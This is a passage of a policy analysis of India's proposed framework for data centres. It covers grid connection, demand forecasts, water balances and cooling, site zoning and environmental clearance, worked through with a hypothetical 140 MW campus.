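
Large data centres may also face a binding national rule. In July 2026 the Central Electricity Authority (CEA), the Union's planning and technical body for the power sector, published draft standards for connecting to the grid. According to Mondaq's *CEA Issues Draft Central Electricity Authority*, the draft requires consumers of 50 MW and above to be able to receive signals from the load despatch centre to vary their power. The CEA could have a user disconnected for breaking the standards. If the draft becomes law in this form, it will apply to the example campus whether or not its state adopts the framework. NITI Aayog's advice would then matter mostly for sites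 between 20 and 50 MW.

The reports don't make clear whether the 20 MW threshold refers to IT load or total demand. A site with 15 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.4 draws 21 MW, so it would exceed the threshold only if the threshold refers to total demand.

Demand response deals with shortages that operators can foresee, but grid controllers also worry about data centres disconnecting suddenly. When the voltage dips, a data centre tends to protect its equipment by switching to its own supply. Samir Chandra Saxena, who heads Grid India, the national grid operator, called these disconnections "silent exits" and warned that 1 to 1.5 GW of load could disconnect at once, The Indian Express reported. In July 2024, 60 data centres in the US state of Virginia switched to their own supply during a single fault, taking 1,500 MW off the grid, according to PV Tech's *Australia’s AEMC proposes new standards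 to prevent data centre blackouts* (2026).

Australia's energy rule-maker has drafted standards that would require large data centres to stay connected through such disturbances, which engineers call ride-through. The coverage of NITI Aayog's framework doesn't mention ride-through, which is surprising given Saxena's warning eight months earlier. The CEA's draft does include ride-through requirements, but it is unclear from Mondaq's summary whether they apply to consumers or only to power plants and storage.

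### Efficiency reports and less diesel

Gupta reports that data centres would disclose their greenhouse-gas emissions, their PUE (total energy use per unit of IT energy) and their CUE (carbon emissions per unit of IT energy).

The ramp-up plan depends on PUE. The example campus fits two phases into 70 MW because, at a PUE of 1.4, each 25 MW of servers needs 35 MW in total. If the real PUE were 1.6, at the top of the range for Indian data centres, each phase would need 40 MW and the second would overload the substation. A DISCOM that sees the first phase's measured PUE can correct the plan before it sanctions the second.

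None of the coverage mentions a maximum PUE for sites. Amsterdam required a PUE of 1.2 or lower in 2020 and China aimed for less than 1.25, according to an article in Deccan Herald by a researcher at the Indian think tank CSTEP. Even without a limit, PUE reporting would give states the data to set a sensible one later.

CUE depends mostly on where the electricity comes from. Renewable-energy developers told CEEW that wind and solar plants in different regions, together with batteries, could meet up to about 80% of a data centre's needs. If that supply is counted as emission-free, the example campus's CUE would fall from 0.98 kilograms per kilowatt-hour to about 0.2. Whether the campus could report the lower figure depends on the accounting method, which the coverage doesn't describe. A company can match its use with renewable energy over a whole year, so that surplus solar power at noon offsets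 coal power at midnight, or hour by hour, which is much harder.

NITI Aayog also wants a phased roadmap for replacing diesel with batteries, green hydrogen (made with renewable electricity) and biofuels, while letting sites keep the backup they need. That condition is realistic. Amazon's Thane plan has one generator for every 2.2 MW, and at the same ratio the example campus would have 64. To supply 140 MW for a full day without the generators, the campus would need batteries holding 3,360 megawatt-hours, about 1% of all the battery storage the CEA thinks India will need in 2035–36.

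Batteries can replace diesel generators first in short interruptions, which are the most common. Biofuels may be the easier replacement in long outages, because some of them can run in existing engines. States will also have to make sure that demand response doesn't increase diesel use. A campus could respond to every evening signal by starting its generators, and it would then burn more diesel than before unless the state counts only batteries and real reductions in consumption.

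### How much demand is coming

The Central Electricity Authority (CEA) told states in 2026 that the grid might be under threat, which would strengthen the case for all these checks. ThePrint reported in April that the CEA had urged Maharashtra, Andhra Pradesh, Telangana and Tamil Nadu to forecast data-centre demand, plan enough generation to meet it and strengthen their networks. The message was part of the CEA's *National Generation Adequacy Plan (2026-27 to 2035-36)*, published in March. Outlook Business, citing Mint, wrote that the CEA would also direct states and DISCOMs to include data centres in their resource adequacy plans, which show how they will meet future demand.

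Patil told ThePrint that a sudden surge could draw half a gigawatt and that, without stronger lines, the voltage fluctuation could trip the grid. Murali Krishna Gannamani, whose company Fluentgrid works on infrastructure for Google's data centre in Visakhapatnam, was more confident. Gannamani said Andhra had dedicated lines and would meet its plan for 5 GW by 2030. Gannamani has a commercial interest in that plan, but dedicated lines do address part of Patil's concern.

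The Power Ministry's projections of data centre demand have risen quickly. In March 2026 it expected data centres to need 13.56 GW by 2031–32. In July, junior power minister Shripad Naik told Parliament that AI data centres would add 26.3 GW by the same year, according to Business Standard's *AI data centres to add 26.3 GW to India's power demand*. That is nearly 7% of the 388 GW national peak that the CEA expects that year.

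The ministry also gave a parliamentary committee the lower projection and a figure of about 16.4 GW for 2040, according to Business Standard's *AI, data centre load to figure in power ministry's revised demand outlook*. A new national survey of electricity demand is under way and should eventually replace both.

On 14 October, as NITI Aayog was launching the framework, Agarwal told an industry event that data-centre demand would rise from 1.6 GW to 26 GW in six years (Keshari, 2026, *Electricity data sharing framework to launch this month*). That is hard to reconcile with Karandikar's estimate, given the same day, of 1 to 2% of national consumption. Even at half load, 26 GW would use about 114 terawatt-hours a year. That would be 2% of the total only if India consumed 5,700 terawatt-hours, nearly three times what it uses now. The power minister does expect consumption per person to triple,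 but by 2037. The CEA's chairperson, Ghanshyam Prasad, also expects 24 to 26 GW, with only a limited effect on overall demand (Webindia123, 2026, *India's data-centre capacity may surge to 2426 GW* [sic]).

The 26 GW figure is probably too high as a forecast. To reach it, India would have to add about 4 GW a year, many times its recent pace. Officials told The Indian Express that they based the figure on the projects states had received, and many proposed data centres never open. Lists of such proposals can overstate demand. By Chopra's figures, large customers in Texas applied for 198 GW of connections in the first quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice the highest demand the Texas grid has ever served.

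This uncertainty is a good argument for staged approval. A state that builds lines for every proposal may leave its consumers paying for unused substations, while one that ignores the proposals may run short of capacity. Tying each block of load to a finished upgrade and a payment can limit both risks, even if the state misjudges total demand. The state still has to start some upgrades early, because a substation can take longer to build than the data centre it serves.

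### When data centres leave the DISCOM

The ramp-up plan assumes that a data centre buys its power from the local DISCOM. In May 2026 Naidu reported that Andhra Pradesh had recently allowed data-centre companies to obtain their own distribution licences. State regulators can grant such licences under the Electricity Act of 2003, but before Andhra Pradesh's change, private licensees had been companies like Tata Power that supply everyone in an area. Naidu's article does not name a data-centre operator that has received a licence.

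A licence would let an operator buy directly from power producers, build its own feeders and sell contracted power it doesn't need. The operator would also take on a distributor's duties, including buying about a third of its power from renewable sources. Another part of the same act lets operators generate power on site without a generation licence. For this, Chopra recommends gas engines, which would shorten the wait for a connection but add to the site's emissions.

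Operators also have a large financial reason to leave. Indian industrial customers pay more than the cost of supplying them so that farmers and households can pay less. Ram Soni of the consultancy Praxis Global Alliance told Naidu that this premium is often 2 to 4 rupees per kilowatt-hour. At full load, the example campus would pay a premium of 245 to 490 crore rupees a year, compared with its one-off 70 crore share of the grid upgrade. A state could therefore follow NITI Aayog's cost rule, recover all it spent on transformers, and still lose several times that amount each year if the customer left.

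The DISCOM loses revenue when an existing customer leaves for another supplier. It loses less when a new campus buys power elsewhere, if that campus would never have come to the state on the DISCOM's terms. Commercial and industrial users account for 40 to 43% of electricity demand, and Girishkumar Kadam of the rating agency ICRA says some are already moving to other suppliers. Kadam thinks compensation rules and tariff changes could soften the effect on DISCOMs.

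Unless it generates all its power on site, an operator with a private licence still depends on the state's substations and high-voltage lines, so the 70 MW limit in the example still applies. But the licence removes a check on the load. The framework has the DISCOM and the developer prepare the ramp-up plan together, and here they would be the same company, sanctioning its own load. The state transmission utility would have to enforce the limit alone. The CEA's draft standards would help, because they apply to distribution licensees as well as to large consumers connected at 33 kV or above.

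## Water and cooling: checking supply over 20 to 30 years

Under NITI Aayog's framework, a state would prepare what Hindustan Times quotes as a "20-30 year seasonal catchment water balance" before approving a data centre. The balance compares the water available in each season with everyone's needs across a catchment, the area of land that drains into the same river. It probably covers such a long period because a state can't add rain to a dry river basin, whereas a transmission utility can build a bigger substation when one is full. The state also has to know how much water the data centre will take, which depends mostly on its cooling system.

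### How cooling uses water

In evaporative cooling, warm water trickles through a cooling tower while fans blow air across it. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest before it returns to the building. Other sites spray water into the incoming air. Evaporating a litre absorbs about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a site that removes all its heat this way loses about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. It also has to drain some water regularly, because minerals build up in what remains.

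In a closed loop, the same water circulates through sealed pipes, and chillers pass its heat to the outside air, much as a household air conditioner does.

Liquid cooling pipes coolant through metal plates on the chips or immerses the servers in it. Liquids carry heat much better than air. Mytton (2021), in *Data centre water consumption*, describes a supercomputer experiment in which water removed 96% of the excess heat. The liquid can be fairly warm and still cool a chip, so outdoor fans can often cool the liquid without a chiller. According to the consultancy Roland Berger's *Water demands of the data economy*, liquid cooling can cut water use by 90% or more compared with conventional room air conditioning.

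| Cooling system | Water used on site | Electricity used for cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | High, most of all in hot weather | Low |
| Closed loop with air-cooled chillers | Little after filling | High, most of all in hot weather |
| Liquid cooling with dry outdoor coolers | Little after filling | Low if the coolant can run warm |
| Liquid cooling with cooling towers | High | Low |

The terms "closed loop" and "liquid cooling" describe the plumbing inside the building, and a site with either can still send its heat to a cooling tower, which evaporates water. A senior official overlooked this in Business Standard's *Govt assuages concerns over impact on water supplies amid data centre surge* (2026), saying that closed-loop, air and direct-to-chip systems reduce daily water demand to near zero and that the government was working to have all new data centres use them. The claim about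 water demand is right if the outdoor equipment cools without evaporating water. Amazon has promised that its closed-loop cooling at Thane will consume no water, and a state could check such a promise by looking at the equipment planned for the roof and yard.

Dry cooling also affects the power plan. If air-cooled chillers raised the example campus's PUE from 1.4 to 1.5, its first two phases would need 75 MW, which is 5 MW more than the substation has free. A state that gives the water and power checks to separate offices could easily miss this shortfall.

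Water demand also varies through the year. According to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), American data centres with evaporative cooling use much of their water on the hottest days, even when their annual total is modest. A large data centre can often need more than a million US gallons (3.8 million litres) on a summer day, and some planned sites may need eight times that. In most of India the hottest weeks come just before the monsoon, when rivers and reservoirs are low. Gupta reports that NITI Aayog therefore wants states to assess cooling needs under peak-summer conditions and to measure WUE (litres used on site per kilowatt-hour of IT energy) taking account of the local climate, water source and cooling technology.

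The climate also affects which cooling system makes sense. Evaporative cooling works best in dry air, so it saves less electricity on humid coasts and the most in hot inland places, which often have the least water to spare.

### How much water the example campus needs

At full load, the example campus's servers use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. At an illustrative WUE of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, the campus would need about 1,577 million litres of water a year, or 4.3 million a day. That daily amount would supply 32,000 people at 135 litres each, the official urban norm cited in Deccan Herald's *As AI data centre boom strains water security*.

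A much higher estimate appeared in coverage of the framework's release. Mohit Kapoor, an adviser to a steel manufacturers' association, told Gupta that each megawatt of capacity needs roughly 26 million litres a year, a figure he credited to a hydrologist. At that rate, the campus would need 7.1 million litres a day.

The hydrologist is almost certainly Shashank Palur of WELL Labs, a research organisation. Kava (2026), in *In Bengaluru’s water-stressed areas sit most of its data centres*, reports that Palur used the same figure to estimate that the city's data centres consume 20 million litres a day. But the figure is older than that. The University of Oxford's *The true cost of water-guzzling data centres* gives 26 million litres a year for a 1 MW site with traditional cooling. Mytton gives 25.5 million for a 1 MW site with cooling towers or water sprays, citing an earlier publication. Deloitte's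 projection of 1.4 million litres a day for a 20 MW site, quoted by The Water Network, also works out at about 25.5 million per megawatt a year. These sources may all be repeating a single estimate, so their agreement does not necessarily confirm it.

That estimate fits an older kind of data centre. It implies a WUE of about 3 litres per kilowatt-hour, roughly what a site with a PUE of 2 would evaporate if it removed all its heat with water. Traditional data centres still reported a PUE of 1.93 in 2020, according to Mytton. A fully evaporative site with a PUE of 1.4 would evaporate about 2.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, in addition to the water it drains.

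Companies report even lower water use. STT GDC India, one of the largest operators, disclosed withdrawals of 1,149 million litres in its 2024 sustainability report, according to Down To Earth's *India’s digital thirst*. Shah and Mani (2025), in *Water-guzzling data centres could strain fragile ecosystems along coasts*, put the company's capacity at 400 MW. That works out to 2.9 million litres per megawatt, about a ninth of Palur's figure. A full site probably uses more per megawatt, because some of the 400 MW may have been empty or unfinished. The US research institute EPRI (2025) uses a similarly low WUE of 0.36 in its example of a 150 MW site.

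The table applies each estimate to the example campus at full load.

| Basis | WUE, litres per kWh | Campus, million litres a day |
|---|---|---|
| Palur's 26 million litres per MW a year | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| Illustrative WUE | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Tripathi and colleagues' typical 100 MW site | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| EPRI's example | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| STT GDC India's reported withdrawal | 0.33 | 0.8 |

Water use per megawatt varies too widely for a state to judge an application by a single figure. The state would do better to ask the developer for the cooling design and the expected water use in May, then check both against meter readings once the first phase is running.

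Without meters, estimates of data centres' water use can differ widely, as they do in Karnataka. The state's IT department told Kava that all 32 data centres there together use about 4 million litres a day, a fifth of Palur's figure for Bengaluru alone. The department based its number on informal conversations with operators. Palur's figure is close to what you get by multiplying 26 million litres per megawatt per year by the 292 MW that the department lists for 18 of the sites. Bengaluru's water board had not tracked supplies to data centres separately, and pollution-control officials could not say how much water a data centre needs.

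The national totals are just as uncertain. Deccan Herald reports a NatConnect Foundation estimate of up to 37.5 billion litres a year, or up to 25 million litres for each of India's 1,500 MW. BBC's *India's data centre boom confronts a looming water challenge* gives 150 billion litres for 2025 and 358 billion for 2030. The 2025 figure would mean 100 million litres per megawatt, about four times the estimate for traditional evaporative cooling. It may include water used by power stations, which WUE leaves out. But power stations would add only about 40 billion litres at the American average of 2.18 litres per kilowatt-hour generated, which Mytton cites, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

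### The water behind a chatbot's answer

Rajesh Pant, a former national cyber security coordinator, told Gupta that ChatGPT uses 250 millilitres of water to answer five questions. Karnataka's IT minister, Priyank Kharge, had given the state assembly a figure of 500 millilitres, according to South First's *Why Karnataka is reviewing its data centre policy amid water concerns*.

Both figures probably come from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, a 2023 paper by researchers at the University of California, Riverside. They estimated that GPT-3, a model from 2020, used about 500 millilitres of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses, or 50 to 250 millilitres for five. Pant quoted the top of that range and Kharge doubled it. Submer's *10 Myths About AI Data Centers and Water* (2026) points out that the researchers calculated their figure from public data rather than meter readings. Submer also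 reports that Shaolei Ren, one of the researchers, now puts the total nearer 15 millilitres per prompt, or 75 for five. Submer sells cooling equipment, so it has an interest in calming these worries.

By a rough calculation, 50 millilitres per question also seems too high. At a WUE of 1.8, that much water corresponds to 28 watt-hours of computing, enough to run an Nvidia H100 chip at full power for well over two minutes. If the 50 millilitres includes water used at power stations, the time falls to just under a minute. An ordinary question takes a chip a few seconds, and the chip usually works on many users' questions at once. A long research task could well use more.

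For a state the argument is mostly a distraction, since it has to decide about campuses and needs to know litres per day.

### A balance that passes for the year and fails in May

The balance counts four kinds of supply: surface water from rivers, lakes and reservoirs; groundwater; municipal water piped by a utility; and treated wastewater, which is sewage made clean enough to reuse. Groundwater should count only up to the rate at which rain refills it. The state also has to avoid counting the same water twice, for instance when a city draws its municipal supply from a river already listed as surface water.

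The state compares these with the needs of households, farms, industry and the new data centre. In the invented catchment below, the municipal supply comes from outside the area. The example campus is fully built and uses 7 million litres a day in May, about 1.6 times its average daily use.

| Million litres a day | Average over the year | May |
|---|---|---|
| Surface water | 60 | 12 |
| Groundwater | 30 | 22 |
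| Municipal supply | 20 | 18 |
| Treated wastewater | 14 | 14 |
| **Total supply** | **124** | **66** |
| Households | 38 | 40 |
| Farms | 50 | 12 |
| Existing industry | 10 | 10 |
| **Left over for new users** | **26** | **4** |
| Example campus | 4.3 | 7 |
| **Balance with the campus** | **+21.7** | **−3** |

Over the year, the campus would take a sixth of the water left over, so a state that checked only the annual figures would approve it. But in May the campus would be 3 million litres a day short. It would probably keep pumping, leaving the people with the shallowest wells short of water.

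The owner could close the gap in three ways. It could stop after two phases, which would need only 3.5 million litres a day in May, and it may have to pause there anyway until the substation upgrade is ready. It could store 93 million litres after the monsoon, though an open reservoir would have to be larger to allow for evaporation. Or it could install dry coolers for the worst weeks, if the grid has enough spare power in May.

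The answer may change again over 20 years. If household demand in May grows by 1% a year, it will rise from 40 to about 49 million litres a day. Existing users would then be almost 5 million litres a day short even without the campus, unless the town treated more of its sewage or farms needed less water. Nobody can forecast rain or crops that far ahead with much confidence, so a state would need to test a few bad cases and recalculate the water balance every few years.

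Raj quotes NITI Aayog as saying that new allocations "should not reduce dependable supply for existing users". The coverage does not define "dependable". Irrigation planners in India commonly take it to mean the flow that a river reaches in three years out of four. A data centre could pass that test and still run short of water one year in four, which would not work for an operator that has promised its tenants constant service. A stricter test would leave less water to allocate.

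The quoted rule covers surface water, groundwater and municipal water, but not treated wastewater, which could be a gap. Palur told Kava that many of Bengaluru's data centres are being built on the city's edge, where farming communities rely on non-potable water. If a campus buys the treated wastewater from a sewage works, farmers downstream can lose their supply even if drinking water is unaffected.

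### An agreement between departments

No single department controls all this water. NITI Aayog therefore wants the authorities for water resources, urban development, drinking water, irrigation, agriculture and industry to sign an agreement before the state approves a project. According to Gupta, it would record:

- Allocations: how much each source will supply. For the example campus, this should include a daily limit for May as well as an annual total.
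- Protected users: whose supply the project must not reduce.
- No-objection certificates: how long each official permission to take water remains valid.
- Drought rules: who has to cut back when water runs low.
- Infrastructure: who is responsible for the pipes, pumps and treatment plants.

The drought rules are likely to cause the most trouble, because some states have already made promises that conflict with them. Karnataka promises in its 2022 to 2027 policy to facilitate uninterrupted water for data centres. Kava reports that in 2025 Bengaluru's water board fined people 5,000 rupees for washing vehicles or watering gardens with drinking water, while data centres in the same areas faced no equivalent restriction. If Karnataka signed an agreement requiring a campus to cut its water use in a drought, it would also have to change its policy.

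Protecting existing water users depends on knowing who they are. A city utility has records of the water it supplies, but a farmer with an unregistered borewell may have none, and so could be left out of the agreement.

### What groundwater permits already require

In much of India, a business that wants to pump groundwater already needs a no-objection certificate from the Central Ground Water Authority or a state body. The certificate limits how much the business may pump, and the business has to meter what it takes. A certificate lasts a few years, while a campus may run for decades, so the agreement would have to settle what happens if the authority refuses to renew it.

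Enforcement is the weak point. Developers in Karnataka must declare their water source, including any borewells, when they apply for approval, but Kava found that no agency later checks whether they use the source they declared. Officials there could not say clearly whether they were approving groundwater for data centres, though Palur believes most data centres use it. Down To Earth found that one data centre site in Devanahalli, on Bengaluru's northern edge, had been allotted 650,000 litres of water a day, with no groundwater permit specified.

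Devanahalli has no year-round river or lake and already extracts 169% of the permissible amount of groundwater. Shah and Mani explain that along India's coast, where fresh groundwater is a thin layer, overpumping can draw in salt water and spoil the aquifer permanently.

### How many sites are in water-stressed places

Kapoor also told Gupta that S&P Global, the financial data company, had warned that 60 to 80% of India's data centres could face high water stress this decade. S&P Global's *Beneath the Surface* defines high stress as a value of 40 or more, in line with the World Resources Institute's atlas of water risk, which compares total water demand with renewable supply. S&P Global measures exposure using the locations of 9,055 data centres. Because this kind of percentage is based on location, a site with dry coolers counts the same as a neighbouring site with cooling towers.

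Down To Earth reports that Planet Tracker, a British non-profit, also found 50 Indian data centres in regions of "extremely high" water stress in 2025. Deloitte counted around 150 data centres operating in India that year, so about a third would be in such regions if the two used similar lists. Either way, the stricter rules that NITI Aayog suggests for water-stressed areas would apply to a good part of the industry. NITI Aayog also treats water stress as a possible reason to rule out a location.

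### Stricter rules where water is short

In high-stress areas, a state could require independent validation of the water source, certified meters and regular reports, along with rainwater harvesting and on-site treatment and storage. Validation would address the gap that Kava found in Karnataka, and it matters even for companies that publish their figures. Nxtra, the data-centre arm of the telecom company Airtel, reported in its 2025 sustainability report that it used 216 million litres of water, and it bought 88% of that from third parties, according to Down To Earth. A third party can be a city utility or a tanker owner with a borewell, and only a check of the source would show which.

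Regular reports would also make companies easier to compare. Nxtra gave no consumption figures for 2023 or 2024, and Adani Enterprises reports water use for its data centres together with its mines, airports and other businesses.

NITI Aayog also wants more use of treated wastewater, which is promising because cooling towers don't need drinking water. Palur told Kava that Bengaluru treats around 80% of its sewage and that data centres there should use no fresh water. A 2015 rule requires thermal plants within 50 kilometres of Bengaluru to cool with treated water, so a gas power plant in the city already takes 15 million litres a day from a sewage works. That is more than three times the example campus's average need. A plant in Chennai supplies 40 million litres a day of highly treated wastewater to an industrial park.

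Bengaluru's water board has so far run only a pilot plant for data centres, which produces 70,000 litres of treated water a day. The example campus would need the output of more than 60 such plants. The board's chairman said it could scale up within six months, but that demand would depend on whether operators chose treated water. Palur wants the state to make its use compulsory, as it did for power plants.

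This is why it is useful that the framework counts non-potable water towards a project's supply only once it is contracted and connected, as Outlook India reports. The same rule applies to renewable power. A case in Los Angeles supports this approach. Mytton describes how the data-centre company Digital Realty faced delays there because its recycled water needed a new pipeline. Without such a rule, a campus could start operating on borewell water while it waited for a pipeline, and then have little reason to switch.

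Where a basin can't spare any more fresh water, the remaining option is desalinated seawater, "where feasible". If desalination takes 4 kilowatt-hours per thousand litres, a reasonable assumption for a modern plant, supplying the example campus's 4.3 million litres a day would need about 0.7 MW on average. That is half a percent of the campus's total demand, and far less than the extra 10 MW it would need if air-cooled chillers raised its PUE to 1.5. On the coast, cooling towers fed with desalinated water could therefore use less electricity than dry cooling.

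Desalinated water is harder to supply inland. Bengaluru is about 900 metres above sea level, and pumping a thousand litres to that height takes at least another 2.5 kilowatt-hours. A data centre could still afford the energy, but someone would have to build a pipeline about 300 kilometres long. Even on the coast, a desalination plant must dispose of its brine, and the campus needs another water source for when the plant stops.

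Visakhapatnam, where Google is building, would be a good place to apply the rule on contracts and connections. The official who spoke to Business Standard said data centres there would mostly use industrial wastewater, treated sewage or desalinated water, but also said their total industrial water demand would come from industrial allocations from the Godavari River and the Polavaram diversion project on it. The river water may be meant as a backup until the other sources are ready. Under NITI Aayog's rule, the state would have to count the river water as the actual supply until then, and show that farms and households could spare it in May.

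## Choosing sites and judging environmental and community effects

A campus with enough power and water can still be in a bad place, such as a flood plain or the edge of a housing estate. NITI Aayog wants states to identify suitable places for data centres before developers apply, and to mark others to avoid. Gupta suggests that the availability and price of land currently tend to determine where data centres are built.

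### Preparing a data-centre-ready zone

The state would first check the land's legal status. Indian land records generally show who claims a plot but do not guarantee the claim, so someone else can claim ownership years after a sale. After verifying the title, the state would check that zoning rules allow a data centre there.

The state would then study the grid, the local substation and the water supply, and confirm that fibre-optic cables reach the site, ideally by two separate routes so that a single cut can't disconnect the campus. It would also check the rights of way needed to run power lines, pipes and cables across roads and other people's land. Gupta's list also includes the time each clearance is likely to take.

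The 10 to 15 years of room for expansion has to cover land, electricity, water, fibre and clearances, and the scarcest of these sets the limit. A zone might have land for 400 MW of total demand, a substation that can supply 280 MW, and 4 million litres of water a day to spare in May. The example campus needs 7 million litres a day in May for its 140 MW, so the zone's spare water would support only 80 MW at that rate. Two phases of the campus would use nearly all of that water.

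Holding 15 years' worth of capacity for data centres keeps it from other industries that could have used it. A state could reduce this loss by reserving the land and rights of way early, because they are hard to obtain later, and building the pipes and substations in stages.

MeitY proposed serviced parks in 2020. In its 2025 draft, it also wanted to encourage states to provide land near industrial corridors, according to Business Standard. Mohit Kapoor, the steel industry adviser, told Gupta that hydrology and grid studies should determine where data centres go.

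### The preference for renewable energy

Raj quotes NITI Aayog as asking states to "prioritise renewable-energy-rich zones with available connectivity where this limits long-distance transmission". The preference applies only "among otherwise suitable sites", so a sunny district with no spare water would therefore be ruled out regardless of its solar potential.

The wording about transmission is sensible, because a data centre beside a solar park can use the park's power without long-distance transmission. But the example campus still needs 140 MW after sunset, so unless it has enough storage nearby, the state has to build almost the same lines to bring power in. A nearby wind farm would reduce the need for lines more, because wind often blows at night.

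"Connectivity" here could mean grid access or fibre, and a good zone needs both. India's power industry usually uses the word for permission to connect to the transmission grid, while data-centre companies would probably read it as fibre.

### Red zones and future climate risk

Hindustan Times gives four grounds for marking a place as a red zone: exposure to hazards, water stress, conflicts over land use, and inadequate infrastructure. Infrastructure, unlike an earthquake fault, can change within a few years, so a state would have to redraw the map as it built substations and pipelines.

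Under the framework, states should consider future coastal, flood, cyclone, seismic, heat and ecological risk, "not only current hazard maps". GFDRR, a disaster-risk fund managed by the World Bank, explains in *Making a Riskier Future* that most risk assessments are static, even though the hazard, the number of people and buildings exposed to it, and their vulnerability all change.

A hypothetical coastal site is 3.2 metres above sea level, in a state that restricts building where the annual chance of flooding exceeds 1%. On today's map, a flood with a 1% annual chance reaches 3.0 metres. In this example, every extra 0.2 metres of height makes a flood a third as likely, and higher seas, sinking land and stronger storms together raise flood levels by 0.4 metres over 40 years.

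| | Today | In 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the flood with a 1% annual chance | 3.0 m | 3.4 m |
| Height of the site | 3.2 m | 3.2 m |
| Annual chance that a flood reaches the site | about 0.3% | about 3% |
| Result under the 1% rule | Allow | Restrict |

The site passes on the current map but fails on the future one, although the water level changes by less than the height of a chair. It fails because sea level rise and storm surge combine. CoastAdapt's *basics of undertaking a risk assessment*, an Australian guide, explains that the two together flood more land than either would alone.

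A developer could respond that it will raise the ground by 0.4 metres to bring the odds of flooding back to today's level. That might be a good reason to allow the project with conditions. But the state would still have to check whether the access road and the public substation would stay dry, and whether the raised ground would push floodwater towards the neighbours.

CEEW found that companies and others in the industry increasingly consider heat, flooding and earthquakes when choosing sites. Developers have more reason to study these risks than to study a data centre's effects on nearby residents.

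### Looking at several projects together

Gupta mentions planning by node as well as by campus and corridor. A node is presumably a cluster of campuses that share a substation or a water source, and a corridor would then be a chain of nodes along a transmission line or fibre route.

Approving projects one at a time can miss their combined effect, even when every application is accurate. India's noise rules limit residential areas to 45 decibels at night. Suppose the cooling fans of one campus produce 44 decibels at a nearby home, and a second, equally loud campus opens on the other side. Doubling the sound energy adds 3 decibels, so the home now gets 47, which is over the limit even though each campus complies on its own. The same can happen with lorries on a road, or rainwater running off roofs into one drain.

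In the Visakhapatnam area, for example, the state's environmental authority separately cleared two data-centre parks, at Tarluvada and Rambilli, for companies owned by the Adani Group. Deccan Herald's *Vizag data centres* cites figures from the Human Rights Forum, a civil-rights group, that the parks would together draw 1,626 MW from the grid and have about 354 diesel generators and 2.52 million litres of diesel storage. The group also said the two applications were copies of one template. It opposes the clearances, so this is one side's reading, but a regional plan would have made it harder to treat the parks as unrelated.

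Maharashtra is studying the combined effects of its data-centre projects after approving many of them. According to Hindustan Times' *State expands data centre footprint but appoints panel to probe environmental cost*, the state issued letters of intent for 12 more projects, 11 of them in the Mumbai region. One is a park of about 656 acres in Ambernath, roughly 12 times the size of Amazon's Thane site. The state also appointed a panel under Anil Kakodkar, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, to report within three months on the sector's effects on water, energy, air, noise and ecosystems. The panel can still improve the conditions attached to these projects, but it will have less influence over where they are built.

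### Neighbours, waste and the end of a site's life

Large campuses could also have to carry out a community impact assessment. Gupta says it would cover local water supplies, roads, drainage, emissions, noise, waste, emergency access and land use, and Hindustan Times also lists local employment. The state would provide for consultation with the people affected and a grievance procedure.

Consultation is most useful while a developer can still move the generators to the far side of the plot or choose another plot. A grievance procedure deals with problems nobody predicted, such as a hum that keeps people awake once the fans are running. It is useful only if an official can order repairs, and the reports don't specify who that would be. They also don't define how big a campus must be to count as large.

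Developers would need plans for electronic waste, batteries, hazardous waste, diesel systems, the disposal of IT equipment and the eventual dismantling of the site. If the example campus ran 100,000 AI chips, eight to a server, it would have 12,500 servers. At a typical weight of about 130 kilograms each, they would total about 1,600 tonnes. An operator that replaced them every five years would dispose of about 8,000 tonnes over 25 years, not counting racks, cables and batteries.

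Much of that equipment has resale value, and India's e-waste rules already require large users to hand discarded electronics to registered firms. There is a bigger gap in provision for dismantling the site. A company that closes a campus has little reason to pay for removing fuel tanks and cleaning the soil, and if the owner is a subsidiary with no other assets, the state may be unable to make anyone pay. Requiring a deposit or bank guarantee at the start, as mining regulators often do, would deal with this. The reported recommendations include a decommissioning plan but no such deposit.

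### What environmental clearance already requires

The environment ministry told Parliament in August 2026 that a data centre needs environmental clearance only as part of a large building or development project (Singh, *AI data centres don't need standalone environmental clearance, says govt*). The threshold is more than 20,000 square metres of built-up area for a building project, and 50 hectares of land or 150,000 square metres of built-up area for a township or area development project.

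The area-development threshold is based on area rather than power capacity. At 140 acres (57 hectares), the example campus would be above it. If the campus were built as densely as Amazon's Thane site, it would need only 18 acres and might count as an ordinary building project, even though its servers, heat output and generators would be the same. New York's one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, imposed in 2026, instead used an electricity threshold of 50 MW.

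The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Environment Impact Assessment Notification 2006 and Subsequent Amendments* (2006) sets out the procedure. A developer applies to a state authority, and an expert committee examines the application. Category B1 projects need an environmental impact assessment report, while Category B2 projects do not. Building and area development projects are exempt from public consultation, which for other B1 projects normally includes a hearing near the site.

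| | Existing clearance rules for a large building project | NITI Aayog's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of site | Developer chooses it before applying | State maps ready zones and red zones first |
| Local people | No compulsory consultation | Consultation and a grievance procedure |
| Nearby projects | Developer describes combined effects on its own form | State plans by campus, node and corridor |
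| Legal force | Binding | Advisory |

The existing rules are stronger than the advice in some ways. Construction can't start without clearance, and the authority can cancel a clearance that a developer obtained with false information. The developer must also file compliance reports every six months, and anyone can request them. The ministry told Parliament that the appraisal covers freshwater availability, a water balance and the reuse of wastewater. A state could therefore apply several of NITI Aayog's checks through clearance conditions, without creating a new permit.

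But clearance comes too late to guide the choice of location, because the developer has usually secured the land by then. The exemption from consultation also made more sense for blocks of flats than for sites with hundreds of diesel engines.

The dispute at Visakhapatnam concerns these categories. The authority put the Tarluvada and Rambilli parks in B2, so neither needed an impact assessment report or a hearing. The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre* reports that the authority cleared them on 18 April 2026, ten days before the foundation ceremony. A former city councillor has challenged the clearance of a third site (512 MW) before the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court.

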